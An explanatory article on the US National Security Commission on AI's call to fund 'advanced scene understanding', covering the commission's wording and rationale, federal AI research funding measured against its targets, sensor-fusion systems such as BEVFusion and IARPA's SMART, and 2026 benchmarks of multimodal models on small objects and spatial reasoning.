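# Advanced scene understanding as a research priority of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

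## What the commission asked for, and what government did with it

Scene understanding means using sensor data to work out what is in a place, where it is, how the things relate to each other and what is happening. People do this when they walk into a room. Building software that can do it with data from many sensors at once, in places that keep changing, is a research problem, and such software would have obvious military uses. In 2020 and 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary body that advised the US government, named "advanced scene understanding" among the areas of AI research that should get public money first.

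Congress created the commission in 2018, through the defense authorization act for fiscal 2019. NSCAI's *The Final Report* restates the commission's mandate, which was to recommend to the President and Congress how to advance AI for national security and defense. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. Executives of Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft were also members. The commission published the report in March 2021 and dissolved that October.

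### One sentence in two documents

The commission described the priority in one sentence. It first appeared in March 2020 as the last of six areas in the NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), a memo the commissioners timed for that year's budget decisions. A year later it was one of eleven areas listed on page 441 of the Final Report, in the NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the "Blueprint for Action" that turns chapter 11 into detailed steps. The other ten were new directions in machine learning, testing and verification, robustness, settings with many interacting AI systems, AI for simulation and design, personal privacy, risk assessment, human-AI teaming, autonomous systems, and more general AI.

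Between the two documents, the commission revised its wording for all five of the other original areas. For example, it added a passage on adversarial attacks to robustness and one on hybrid methods to machine learning. It left the wording on scene understanding unchanged, and it is unclear whether this reflects satisfaction or inattention.

The commission wanted researchers "to evolve perceptual models to incorporate multi-source and multi-modal information" for "enhanced actionable awareness and insight" in "complex, dynamic environments and scenarios". An example helps explain these technical terms. A drone circles over a road bridge at dusk, with ten trucks on or near the bridge, a few of them under trees.

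A perceptual model is software that turns raw sensor readings into a description of the world. The most familiar kind, an object detector, finds the objects in an image and names the class of each. Suppose there are ten trucks near the bridge, and the detector marks eight things as trucks, but two of them are sheds. Its precision, the share of its detections that are correct, is six out of eight, or 75%. Its recall, the share of the actual trucks that it found, is six out of ten, or 60%. Setting the software to report fainter candidates usually raises recall by finding more of the trucks under the trees, but lowers precision by marking more sheds as trucks. Even a perfect detector would leave out a good deal, such as that the trucks are queuing because the first one has broken down.

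"Multi-modal" refers to data of several kinds. A visible-light camera records reflected light, which gives fine detail and color by day but little after dark. A thermal infrared camera records heat, so a running engine stands out at night, but a truck that has cooled to the temperature of the road may not show up. Radar sends out radio waves and times the echoes. It measures distance and speed and works through cloud and smoke, but its picture is coarse and hard for people to read. Lidar does the same with laser pulses and builds a precise three-dimensional map of points, but it has a shorter range and works poorly in fog. Text is also a modality, and a radio message that a bridge is closed may explain more than any of the images.

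"Multi-source" and "multimodal" mean different things, though people often confuse them. A source is a particular supplier of data. Two drones with identical color cameras are two sources with one modality, while one drone with a color camera and a thermal camera is one source with two modalities. With two sources, software has to decide whether the truck in one drone's video is the same truck as in the other's, and with two modalities it has to match a patch of color to a patch of heat. The commission asked for both at once and did not specify how to fuse the data.

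"Actionable awareness and insight" is the vaguest part of the request. Military writing helps clarify it by distinguishing awareness from understanding. *Explainable AI for Intelligence Augmentation in Multi-Domain Operations* (2019) defines situational understanding as the result of applying analysis and judgment to awareness of a situation, to work out how the factors relate and what threats or opportunities follow. In the bridge example, awareness is knowing that there are ten trucks and where they stand, while insight is concluding that the column cannot move for an hour. That conclusion is actionable only if it reaches someone who can use it while it is still true. Accuracy on a fixed set of photographs therefore measures only part of what the commission wanted.

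The environments, finally, were to be "complex" and "dynamic". Complexity includes clutter, which in sensing usually means background objects or stray echoes that hide the thing of interest, and "dynamic" adds change over time. A January 2021 draft of the NSCAI's Final Report shows what the commissioners had in mind, and it sets a near-term and a long-term goal for the area. In the near term, a system should sense that its surroundings have changed fundamentally, alert its human operator, and switch to a perceptual model better suited to the new conditions, if one exists. In the long term, it should maintain a working perceptual model across many changing environments.

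The near-term goal concerns distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. A detector trained on clear desert footage may perform badly over a snowy forest, and its output may not show that anything is wrong. The draft sets the modest and fairly sensible goal of building a model that can detect unfamiliar conditions before building one that works everywhere. The one-sentence version in the Blueprint leaves all of this out.

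### Why the commission thought government should pay

The Blueprint lists areas that should be critical to the AI technology that will underpin national security and economic growth, and that "may not receive significant private-sector investment". The 2020 memo had described them slightly differently, as areas where the country could not rely on current levels of investment.

Scene understanding easily meets the first half of the test. The commission gave no figures to support the second half, for perception or any other area, and its own example is evidence against it. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, an introductory chapter of the NSCAI's Final Report, gives the hypothetical example of drone feeds overlaid with maps, building layouts and other visual data so that first responders could grasp an emergency at a glance. It ties this directly to "multi-modal, multi-source data". The example's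 footnote cites the website of Edgybees, a private company that was already selling software to put map data over live aerial video.

The commission could have made a stronger argument by distinguishing perception software that sells commercially from software needed mainly on the battlefield. Companies have good reason to pay for software that reads street scenes or family photographs, because customers will buy it. They have much less reason to pay for software that matches radar echoes to thermal video over a river under shellfire. With that distinction, the commission's test would have identified a fairly clear gap in the market. As written, the test covers all of perception, including the parts that large firms went on to fund when they built commercial models that take in images along with text. By 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a nonprofit that Schmidt founded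 to carry on the commission's work, was describing an AI market dominated by OpenAI, Google and other well-resourced firms (SCSP, 2024).

The commission gave more concrete military reasons in *AI and Warfare*, chapter 3 of its Final Report. It described how forces at the time found and struck targets by passing data in series from a sensor, through several people, to a platform that could shoot. AI would automate some of the steps in between. It would also allow something closer to a web, in which software combines data from many sensors and sends usable information to people and machines in every domain. The commissioners expected this to make target identification more accurate and reduce collateral damage, but they cited no test results for that forecast in the chapter.

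The January draft adds detail about sensing. "Smart" sensors near the fighting would process raw data and select what to send, which matters when a radio link can carry only a fraction of the video. Computer vision would cut the hours people spend going through footage, the job for which the Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017. Software would combine data across sources, types of intelligence and levels of classification, which the commission said was not then possible. The commission expected intelligence work as a whole to gain more from rapid adoption of AI than any other national security mission.

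### What the sentence left out

The Blueprint sets no budget line, date or measure of success for advanced scene understanding. The draft table has columns for "near" and "long" with no years in them. The closest the Blueprint comes to naming a responsible agency is listing all eleven areas under actions for the Office of Science and Technology Policy, a White House office that coordinates research across government.

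The commission gave specific figures for some of its proposals. The same Blueprint asks for 30 additional AI research institutes at a total of $600 million, and puts the cost of a proposed award for leading researchers at about $5.5 million a person. The 2020 memo divides its proposed increase among agencies, but not among the six research areas. It allots $450 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF), $300 million to the Department of Energy, $125 million to the National Institutes of Health, and smaller sums to others.

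The commission set no measurable target for scene understanding, so nobody can check whether the priority was met in the way one can check whether 30 institutes opened. A target such as "90% recall on vehicles in smoke, with two modalities, by 2025" would have been easy to write and might well have been wrong, but it would at least have helped a program manager decide what to fund. One can still check whether government created the organizations and provided the money that the commission wanted for its whole list of priorities.

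### The foundation and the $32 billion

The largest institution the commission proposed was a National Technology Foundation, an independent agency alongside the NSF that would move research from the laboratory toward engineering and the market. The commission wanted the foundation's budget to grow to $20 billion a year by fiscal 2026, with AI first on its list of technologies.

Congress never created it, but a weaker version became a new directorate within the existing NSF. Ambrose (2022), in *NSF Stands Up Directorate for Technology, Innovation, and Partnerships*, reported that the agency set it up in March 2022, its first new directorate in 30 years. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, had argued in ITIF's *Congress Backs Billions for Tech R&D Though Enactment Uncertain* (2021) that a free-standing agency would be more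 effective. He also said that scientists had resisted the idea of government asking them to work on a national mission and holding them accountable for it.

Later in 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act authorized $20 billion for the directorate over fiscal 2023 to 2027. That averages $4 billion a year, a fifth of the annual rate the commission had in mind. An authorization only permits spending; Congress has to appropriate the money separately, and it appropriated far less. *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF’s TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025), from the think tank ITIF, asked for at least $1 billion for the year.

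The commission asked Congress to double non-defense funding for AI research every year, from a baseline of $1 billion in fiscal 2020 to $32 billion by fiscal 2026. Five annual doublings starting in fiscal 2022 would reach that target. The table compares that path with totals from NITRD, the federal program that coordinates and tallies computing research, and from NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The fiscal 2020 figure comes from the commission's memo.

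| Fiscal year | Commission's path | Federal AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion (baseline) | $0.97 billion (request) |
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.12 billion (actual) |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $2.98 billion (enacted) |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.32 billion (request) |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.8 billion (request) |

Spending grew to roughly three times the baseline by 2023, then flattened just as the increases the commission had called for became steep. The request for 2026 is less than a tenth of the target. Congress may enact more or less than the request, but no plausible revision would close the $29 billion gap.

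Even these totals overstate non-defense spending. NITRD describes its 2023 to 2025 series as non-defense, but the agencies in it include defense bodies. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* covers the fiscal 2025 request for "core" AI, meaning work whose main emphasis is AI. It lists $314 million for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and $233 million for the rest of the Department of Defense. Together they make up more than a quarter of the core total, which leaves about $1.4 billion for civilian agencies.

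The commission also wanted total federal research funding to reach at least 1% of gross domestic product. The Congressional Research Service estimates that funding at $192.2 billion for fiscal 2025, with $181.4 billion requested for 2026. Both amounts are roughly 0.6% of an economy of about $30 trillion.

### Perception in later federal plans

Federal accounts do not track spending on scene understanding, so it is impossible to say how much of this money went to it. NITRD's notes to its figures for fiscal 2023 to 2025 list general methods for machine vision as an example of core AI research. They put work on robots in a second category and data analysis in a third. A project to help a robot interpret a busy street could reasonably be counted in any of the three.

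Perception remains among the government's stated aims. The NITRD supplement of May 2026 lists it first among the "foundational AI capabilities" that deserve investment, ahead of representation, learning, planning and reasoning. The supplement also describes federal AI research as deliberately complementing what industry funds, a milder version of the commission's private-investment test. But the list includes only the word "perception", with nothing about combining sources or modalities. Computer scientists have treated perception as a basic part of AI for decades, so its inclusion in 2026 is weak evidence that anyone was following the commission.

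Researchers have done work that fits the commission's description. Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory that does much of its research for the Defense Department, has a project called Full Scene Extraction, which aims to let robots perceive and reason at the same time in complex, fast-changing scenes. Its researchers adapt large general-purpose models, an approach the 2020 memo did not mention.

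By August 2026 Schmidt's nonprofit, SCSP, was arguing that the technology for automated analysis of imagery could finally do what had been hoped of it, and that institutions were now the obstacle. *Sensing the Threat* (2026) says that sensors produce more images in a day than the Cold War system handled in a year, and that US agencies still rely mainly on people to look at them. SCSP exists to press government to adopt AI faster, so this is an advocate's reading. If it is right, the shortfall in research money mattered less than the commission feared, and the harder problem was getting agencies to use what researchers and companies had already built.

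## Combining sensors with purpose-built systems, up to 2022

When the commission drafted its sentence, engineers generally built scene-understanding systems from separate parts. They trained each part for one task, on examples people had labeled for that task, and fed the output of one part into the next.

### A chain of trained parts

An object detector usually ran first and drew a box around each object it could classify. Segmentation gave a finer picture by labeling every pixel (road, water, truck, sky), so a bridge came out as an outline instead of a box. A tracker then compared the boxes in one video frame with those in the next and used position, speed and appearance to match the ones that seemed to be the same object. Trackers tend to swap the identities of two trucks that pass each other.

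Some systems also built a scene graph, in which each object is a node and each relation is a link, such as "truck 2 is behind truck 1". A classifier typically had to judge every ordered pair of objects, which meant 90 pairs for ten trucks. The graph was the closest these systems came to what the commission called insight, because a simple rule applied to it could identify nine trucks queuing behind one that had stopped.

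An error early in such a chain affects every later stage. If the detector misses the broken-down truck, the tracker can't follow it, the graph has no node for it, and the other nine appear to have stopped for no reason. Small error rates also add up. If the detector, the tracker and the relation classifier were each right 90% of the time and erred independently, all three would be right only about 73% of the time.

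*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage system for finding construction sites. The first stage searches a whole region at 10 meters per pixel and outlines candidate sites. The second examines the candidates at 2 meters per pixel and sets everything outside the outlines to zero. It can therefore reject false alarms but cannot recover sites that the first stage missed. However, this design avoids searching the whole region at the finer scale, which would mean processing 25 times as many pixels.

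### Where to combine the data

With more than one sensor, engineers also had to choose where in the chain to fuse the data.

Engineers could fuse the raw sensor data, for example by adding lidar distances to a camera image as an extra layer before any network processes it. This discards nothing, so weak signals from two sensors can together produce a detection. However, the data must be precisely aligned, and noise from one bad sensor affects every later processing step.

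Sensors can also be combined at the last stage of processing, where each has its own detector and a rule combines their final decisions. A team can then replace the radar without retraining the camera software, and if one sensor fails, the others keep working. But each detector discards any signal below its threshold. A truck under trees might appear as a smudge in the camera image and a lukewarm patch in the thermal image, and both detectors might discard it even though the two signals together would have been convincing.

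Much of the research around 2020 focused on fusing learned features, the arrays of numbers in which a neural network encodes edges, textures and shapes in its intermediate layers. Features retain more information than final decisions and are easier to reconcile across sensors than raw readings. Training requires data in which all the sensors recorded the same scenes. The network also learns to rely on the relationships between sensors in that data, so it can fail badly when the weather changes them.

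### What a second sensor adds

A made-up example shows how much room a camera detector can leave for improvement. The ground around a bridge is divided into 20,000 map squares, of which 200, or 1%, contain a vehicle. The detector raises an alarm on 90% of the squares with a vehicle and on 5% of the empty ones. This produces 180 true alarms and, because 19,800 squares are empty, 990 false ones. The probability that a square with an alarm contains a vehicle is 180 out of 1,170, or about 15%.

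Suppose the camera is combined with a radar that raises an alarm on 80% of vehicles and 10% of empty squares, and whose errors are independent of the camera's. The radar confirms 144 of the 180 true alarms but only 99 of the 990 false ones. A square with both alarms therefore holds a vehicle with probability 144/243, or about 59%. This is nearly four times the probability with the camera alone, even though the radar is the worse detector. Each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a vehicle by the sensor's hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 99, the camera multiplies them by 18 and the radar by 8, which gives 144 to 99.

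The calculation depends heavily on independence. An enemy could undermine it by setting out decoy trucks with metal skins. If these decoys cause all 990 false camera alarms and the radar responds to them exactly as it does to trucks, the radar confirms 80% of both groups, 144 true alarms and 792 false ones, and the probability stays at about 15%. Software that assumes independence would still report 59%.

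### Matching places and times

Alarms from two sensors can support each other only if they refer to the same place at the same moment. A truck at 60 kilometers an hour travels about 8 meters in half a second, so a small timing error between sensors can make it appear in two places. Researchers also wanted to combine frames over time to follow an object that passes behind something else. Qin, Chen and colleagues (2022) noted in *UniFusion* that most driving systems gave past frames fixed, equal weights. They built a system that learned the weights.

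Matching locations between a camera image and lidar points is hard because the image is flat and the points are three-dimensional. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes problems with converting either format to the other. Projecting lidar points onto the image can put two points side by side although one is far behind the other. Attaching camera features to lidar points discards over 95% of the features with a typical 32-beam lidar, because it produces so few points.

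BEVFusion converts both camera and lidar data to a map seen from above. It flattens the lidar data along the height axis. For the camera, a network estimates how likely each small patch of the image is to lie at each of 118 distances between 1 and 60 meters. The software spreads the patch's features along the line of sight in proportion to those likelihoods, then pools the features that fall in the same map square. Because the distances are estimates, the two maps never line up perfectly, so another network corrects small offsets.

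Liu and colleagues tested the system on nuScenes, a public set of about 40,000 labeled moments of driving, each with six camera images and a lidar scan. They scored object detection by mean average precision, which averages a detector's precision over a range of recall levels and then over ten object classes. Lidar alone scored 57.6, cameras alone 33.3, and both together 66.4. Cameras did better than lidar at marking out lanes, crosswalks and other parts of the road surface. On a measure of overlap with the true areas, cameras alone scored 56.6, lidar alone 48.6, and both together 62.7. In rain, the fused system beat a lidar-only detector by 10.7 points.

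Later fusion models have surpassed these 2022 results on nuScenes. The shared map also did not make the system fully general. When the researchers trained one model for both tasks, with a shared network for processing the map, its score on the road surface fell from 58.5 to 54.0.

### Working with a missing or failing sensor

Clouds regularly block the view of optical satellites, which are among an analyst's best sensors. In *SpaceNet 6* (2020), Shermeyer, Hogan and colleagues tested how useful earlier optical images are when only radar can get through. They used synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along a flight path. These images have their own distortions because the radar places objects by their distance from the antenna. The top of a tall building can appear in front of its base, and in one image of Rotterdam three riverside skyscrapers seem to jut into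 the water.

The dataset covers 120 square kilometers around Rotterdam's port and outlines 48,000 buildings. Teams could train on both radar and optical images but had to find the buildings in the test areas from radar alone. Entries were scored by F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). A predicted outline counted as correct only if its overlap with the true one was at least half of the area the two covered together. Knowledge from optical images carried over to radar. A network trained first on optical images and then on radar scored 0.21, compared with 0.135 for one trained on radar alone.

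Both scores are poor. Buildings under about 100 square meters were nearly impossible to detect, and recall leveled off at roughly half even for much larger ones. But 0.21 was only the organizers' baseline for competitors to beat. Results on a related task suggest that satellite images were still hard to interpret in 2026. *Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) tested seven pretrained models, each with a simple classifier on top, on sorting satellite images into ten classes of infrastructure. The best had an average F1 of 0.376. Because classifying a site and outlining a building are different tasks, the difference between 0.21 and 0.376 does not measure progress.

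A failing sensor can do more harm than a missing one. Software can recognize a blank input, but a lidar in fog keeps returning points, many of them echoes from droplets. Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) measured the effect of bad weather on detection in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*. They drove 10,000 kilometers through Germany, Sweden, Denmark and Finland with a color camera, lidar, radar and a "gated" camera, which sends out infrared flashes and times its shutter to exclude light reflected by fog. They trained every detector in the table only on clear weather, then tested it in conditions absent from its training data. The table shows average precision for cars at moderate difficulty.

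| Detector | Clear weather | Dense fog |
|---|---|---|
| Color camera alone | 75.8 | 78.3 |
| Lidar alone | 57.3 | 25.2 |
| All four sensors, joined at the start | 76.6 | 69.2 |
| All four sensors, joined just before the output | 78.0 | 68.5 |
| All four sensors, weighted by entropy | 85.6 | 81.5 |

In clear weather, every way of combining the sensors beat the camera alone. In dense fog, the two simple ways did clearly worse than the camera alone. Those networks had learned that lidar and camera normally agree, and they went on trusting the lidar after it had stopped being reliable. (The camera's own score is higher in fog probably because the foggy scenes were easier, with fewer cars hidden behind others, so comparisons within a column are safer than comparisons across them.)

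The best system estimates how much information each sensor provides. For every small patch of each sensor's image, it computes the entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of pixels with a given value. Entropy is zero for a patch of even gray and high for a detailed patch. The network uses these values to strengthen or weaken each sensor's features at each location. During training, the researchers also switched sensors off at random so that the network could not depend on any one of them. Without the entropy weighting, a similar network scored 77.3 in dense fog, slightly below the camera alone. The detectors are now old designs, but the finding that fusion can make a system worse still matters when adding a sensor.

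### A government program: SMART

The US government was already starting a program much like what the commission wanted. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, designed SMART to automate the search of satellite images from several sources. According to its program page, *SMART*, IARPA asked for proposals on February 7, 2020, weeks before the commission's first memo, so the program was not a response to the commission. IARPA (2022) explained that existing tools typically handled a single source, leaving analysts to compare the rest by hand.

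The first target was heavy construction on sites larger than 8,000 square meters. In *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity*, Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues describe how the satellites complement each other. Landsat 8 passes about every 15 days, but its color pixels are 30 meters wide. Sentinel-2 provides 10-meter resolution every 5 to 10 days. The commercial WorldView satellites resolve half a meter or better, but may take one to six months to return to a place. Planet's satellites, added later, provide daily images at a resolution of 3 to 5 meters. One set of algorithms corrects the images for position, atmosphere and differences between sensors. A second set finds the sites, labels the phase of construction and predicts when the work will end.

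Software from Kitware, one of the contractors, produced the most detailed published results. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) reports an average F1 of 43.1% for finding sites across 17 regions, with a range of 0 to 71%. If precision and recall were equal, that average would mean that the system missed more than half of the sites and that more than half of its alerts were wrong. However, the test used only the free Landsat and Sentinel images, and Crall and colleagues show F1 rising over 18 months, including on regions that the evaluators had withheld. Kitware's own account, *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024), says that the company exceeded its detection targets for the program's second phase, but gives no figures.

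IARPA continued the program, which by early 2024 was in its final phase, focused on moving the search technology into other government programs, according to SatNews' *BlackSky Spectra® space-based AI platform selected by IARPA* (2024). Software with these scores could not replace an analyst, but it could suggest where to look first. The program manager, Jack Cooper, had promised something similar, that automated search would never be perfect but could free analysts for harder questions.

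### What these systems could not do

All of these systems worked from a fixed list of classes, and BEVFusion's detector had ten. If a tractor towed a field gun past it, the detector would treat the gun as background or label it as the most similar class on the list. Adding a class required collecting labeled examples and retraining. SMART's list was also narrow, counting a warehouse as heavy construction but not a solar farm or an estate of single-family houses. McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smartflow* that telling such projects apart takes several views over time.

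Entropy weighting handles one form of distribution shift, in which a sensor's signal goes flat. It does not help with an unfamiliar vehicle in bright sunshine, when the sensors produce plenty of signal and nothing indicates a problem. The commission's near-term goal had included warning the operator, but the fog system adjusted its weights without alerting anyone, and Bijelic and colleagues left failure detection to future research.

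These systems also could not explain what a scene meant. SMART's original software could only give an outline, a start and end date, and a phase. Goldberg and colleagues found that even labeling the phase of construction and predicting its end remained difficult, although the list of phases had already been cut to four because the available images did not support finer ones. The problem was still unsolved in May 2026, when Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*, turned SMART's labels into 65,511 questions about single images to train a model that answers in words. They hoped the model could, for example, identify a finished building as probably a data center, but they had no accuracy results yet.

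## Interpreting scenes with general multimodal models, 2021 to 2026

In January 2021, about eight weeks before the commission's Final Report, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that was not limited to a fixed list of classes. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images from the web and their accompanying text, so nobody had to draw boxes or choose classes. Within a few years, image encoders trained this way became a standard part of multimodal models, which take in images or other sensor data together with text and answer in words.

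### Learning classes from captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a caption into a vector of the same length. The training is contrastive, which means that each image must match its own caption better than it matches the other captions in the batch. For a batch of *N* pairs, let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, measured as the cosine of the angle between their vectors and divided by a number called the temperature. Training reduces this loss:

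*L* = −(1/2*N*) Σᵢ [ log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) ) + log( exp(*s*ᵢᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼᵢ) ) ]

The first logarithm rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption.

In a batch of three pairs, a photo of trucks on a bridge might have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own caption, 0.2 with a caption about a ferry and 0.1 with one about a cake. At a temperature of 0.1, the model gives the right caption a probability of 67%, which adds 0.41 to the sum inside the loss. If training raises the first similarity to 0.4, the probability rises to 84% and the amount added falls to 0.17. The model needs only crude features to tell trucks from cake, but CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so it probably also had to tell the photo's caption from captions about trucks on roads, which requires finer features.

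To classify a new image, a user writes a caption for each candidate class, such as "a photo of a field gun", and picks the caption whose vector is closest to the image's. Adding a class takes seconds and requires no new labels or retraining. On ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, CLIP matched a well-known network trained on the test's 1.28 million labeled images, although CLIP had used none of them.

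CLIP was trained on many captioned photos of the kinds of objects it could recognize without task-specific examples. Few captions on the web describe a particular missile launcher seen from above, and OpenAI reported that CLIP performed poorly on satellite images and on counting objects.

### Outlining objects on request

CLIP produces one vector for a whole image, so it can indicate that a field gun is present but not where it is. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM), released in 2023, outlines an object that the user clicks on or draws a box around, but does not name its class. A large network processes the image once, then a small one processes each click in a fraction of a second. Because a click on a wheel could mean the wheel or the whole truck, the model returns several outlines and estimates how good each one is.

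SAM 2 (2024) added a memory of earlier video frames, which helps it follow a truck that disappears behind a tree. SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, accepts a short phrase such as "green truck" and outlines and tracks every match. It therefore does the work of the older chain's detector, segmenter and tracker for any class that a user can describe and the model has learned.

### Adding radar, infrared and depth

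Meta's ImageBind (2023) extended contrastive training to six modalities: images, text, sound, depth, thermal infrared and readings from motion sensors. It did not include radar. Its researchers paired images with each of the other five modalities, but did not pair those five with each other. The model could still match thermal pictures to the right words, because it had been trained to match both to photographs. This greatly reduces data collection, since nobody has to caption thermal footage.

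IBM and the European Space Agency trained TerraMind, an Earth-observation model released in 2025, on radar images, optical images, elevation data and land-cover maps of the same places. During training, the model predicted hidden parts of one type of data from parts of another. It can therefore generate an approximate optical image from radar when clouds block the camera, the problem that SpaceNet 6 posed to its competitors. That image is an informed guess, and an object that left no trace in the radar data will not appear in it. The satellite images used to train TerraMind also have pixels about 10 meters wide, which is detailed enough for mapping crops but too coarse for counting trucks.

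### How a current model reads an image

*Youtu-VL* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a typical design. The software cuts the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. An encoder descended from the CLIP approach turns each patch into a vector that also reflects the surrounding patches. A small network called a projector then combines each two-by-two block of patches into a token, the kind of unit a language model uses for pieces of words. The language model processes the image tokens together with the user's question and writes its answer one token at a time.

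A user can ask this kind of model whether the trucks on the bridge are queuing and why, without a separate classifier to judge all 90 pairs of trucks. But the model does not have to list the objects in the scene before answering, so when the answer is wrong, it is harder to tell whether the model failed to detect the broken-down truck or detected it and made a wrong inference.

### The cost of small objects

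Suppose a drone takes a 4,000 by 3,000 pixel image in which a vehicle fills a 20 by 20 pixel square. In Youtu-VL's design, each token covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the image needs about 11,700 tokens and the vehicle fills 39% of one token's area. Shrinking the image fourfold on each side cuts the total to about 730 tokens, but the vehicle is then 5 pixels across and fills 2.4% of a token's area, with road filling the rest. In models whose tokens cover 28 by 28 pixels, the vehicle would fill about 3%.

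Keeping full resolution therefore takes 16 times as many tokens. If the language model compares every token with every other, it also takes 256 times as many comparisons. The problem is much worse for video, because a model with room for 128,000 tokens could hold only about ten such images, or ten seconds of footage at one frame per second.

Some models get around this problem by scanning a reduced image, then cropping and enlarging the part that seems to matter. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on V\*, a test of finding small details in photographs. GPT-4o, which takes in the image once, scored 66.0%, and o3, which can crop and zoom as it reasons, scored 95.7%. Some of that gain may come from o3's longer reasoning. V\* questions also name the thing to look for, and an analyst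 scanning a valley often has no such hint. A model that crops has the same weakness as the two-stage search for construction sites, because it will not zoom in on a vehicle that leaves no trace in the reduced image.

### Test results from 2026

Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Can Multimodal Large Language Models Truly Understand Small Objects?* They wrote 18,204 four-option questions about what objects were, how many there were and where they were, using objects of at most 1,024 pixels in driving, aerial and underwater images. People scored 82.5%, while GPT-5.2, the best of 15 models, scored 58.97%. The gap was widest in the aerial images, where people scored 82.7% and the best model scored 58.6%.

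The human figures are rough and seem to come from very small samples, since those for driving are all multiples of 1/21 and those for aerial images are multiples of 1/25. Surprisingly, two small models with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) chose the correct box around an object in driving scenes almost 90% of the time, while GPT-5.2 did so 46% of the time. Both small models come from a family trained to give positions in pixels, the format of the answer options, so part of the gap may reflect familiarity with that format rather than better perception.

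The same problem probably affects AD²-Bench, the urban test by Wei and colleagues, which has about 70,000 questions on 10,000 street images, many with rain, fog, snow or darkness. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 61.4%, but it scored 7% on drawing boxes around objects, while a much smaller model from that same pixel-trained family scored 51%. A gap that large looks like a mismatch of coordinate systems, and the low score lowers Gemini's average.

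Wei and colleagues also trained a small model to mark a region and describe what is in it before answering. It averaged 67.7%, up from 55.0% for the model they started with. It had an advantage because some of its training images came from nuScenes, which also supplied images for the test.

*WorldBench* (Yin, Krishnakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of pictures, with 2,000 images of subjects including crabs and checkout pages, and a four-option question for each. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 64.0%, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 61.8%, GPT-5.4 at 58.2% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 53.7%. These scores are a poor guide to how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers rewrote every question until at least one leading model got it wrong. The paper also gives no human score for comparison. The ranking adds little, since model scores on WorldBench have an average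 correlation of 0.94 with scores on three older tests.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the strongest models of late 2026. It tested 25 models on 522 questions about things that an image or video implies without showing, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones or why a man has stopped running after a bus. Models had to answer in their own words and meet every grading criterion. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for people and the five best models.

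| | All | Images | Video | Physical and spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.1 | 94.1 | 91.9 | 94.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 | 53.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 46.6 | 45.5 | 47.9 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41.6 | 47.2 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 36.0 | 41.1 |

A model can answer few of the questions by guessing from the wording. GPT-6 Astra scored 6.6% with the pictures removed. Reviewers dropped any question on which they could not all agree, which favors people, but that is unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 40 points.

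Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause, attributing 53% to misperceiving something visible, 41% to wrong inferences about something out of view, and 5% to faulty logic. Most errors in judging whether something would fit or was within reach concerned size. In wrong predictions of what would happen next, models most often mistook which way something was facing. An analyst watching a column of vehicles needs to judge both their size and which way they are facing.

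### Will larger models fix this?

One explanation for the remaining errors is that models get too few pixels and too few relevant examples, in which case larger models with more data will make fewer errors. The improvement from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol, from 31.2% to 46.6% on the test by Guo and colleagues, supports this. Han and colleagues compared versions of one model and found that the score on aerial images rose from 51.2% at 1 billion parameters to 58.6% at 14 billion. That gain is modest for a model 14 times the size, and the larger version still scored 24 points below people. Extra training on 11,226 questions about small objects added less than two points to another model's scores.

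The other explanation is that the models lack a good internal representation of space and motion, which greater size alone will not provide. Much of the evidence comes from VSI-Bench, a set of questions about distances, sizes and layouts in videos of indoor spaces. Humans scored 79% in its creators' tests. *Thinking with Spatial Code for Physical-World Video Reasoning* (2026) reports that models given raw video, including Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-VL, level off at 50 to 55%, whether they have 4 billion parameters or 230 billion. The researchers then used software to convert the video into an explicit description of the three-dimensional layout. A language model given this description scored 60.0%, and 73.2% when given a perfect one.

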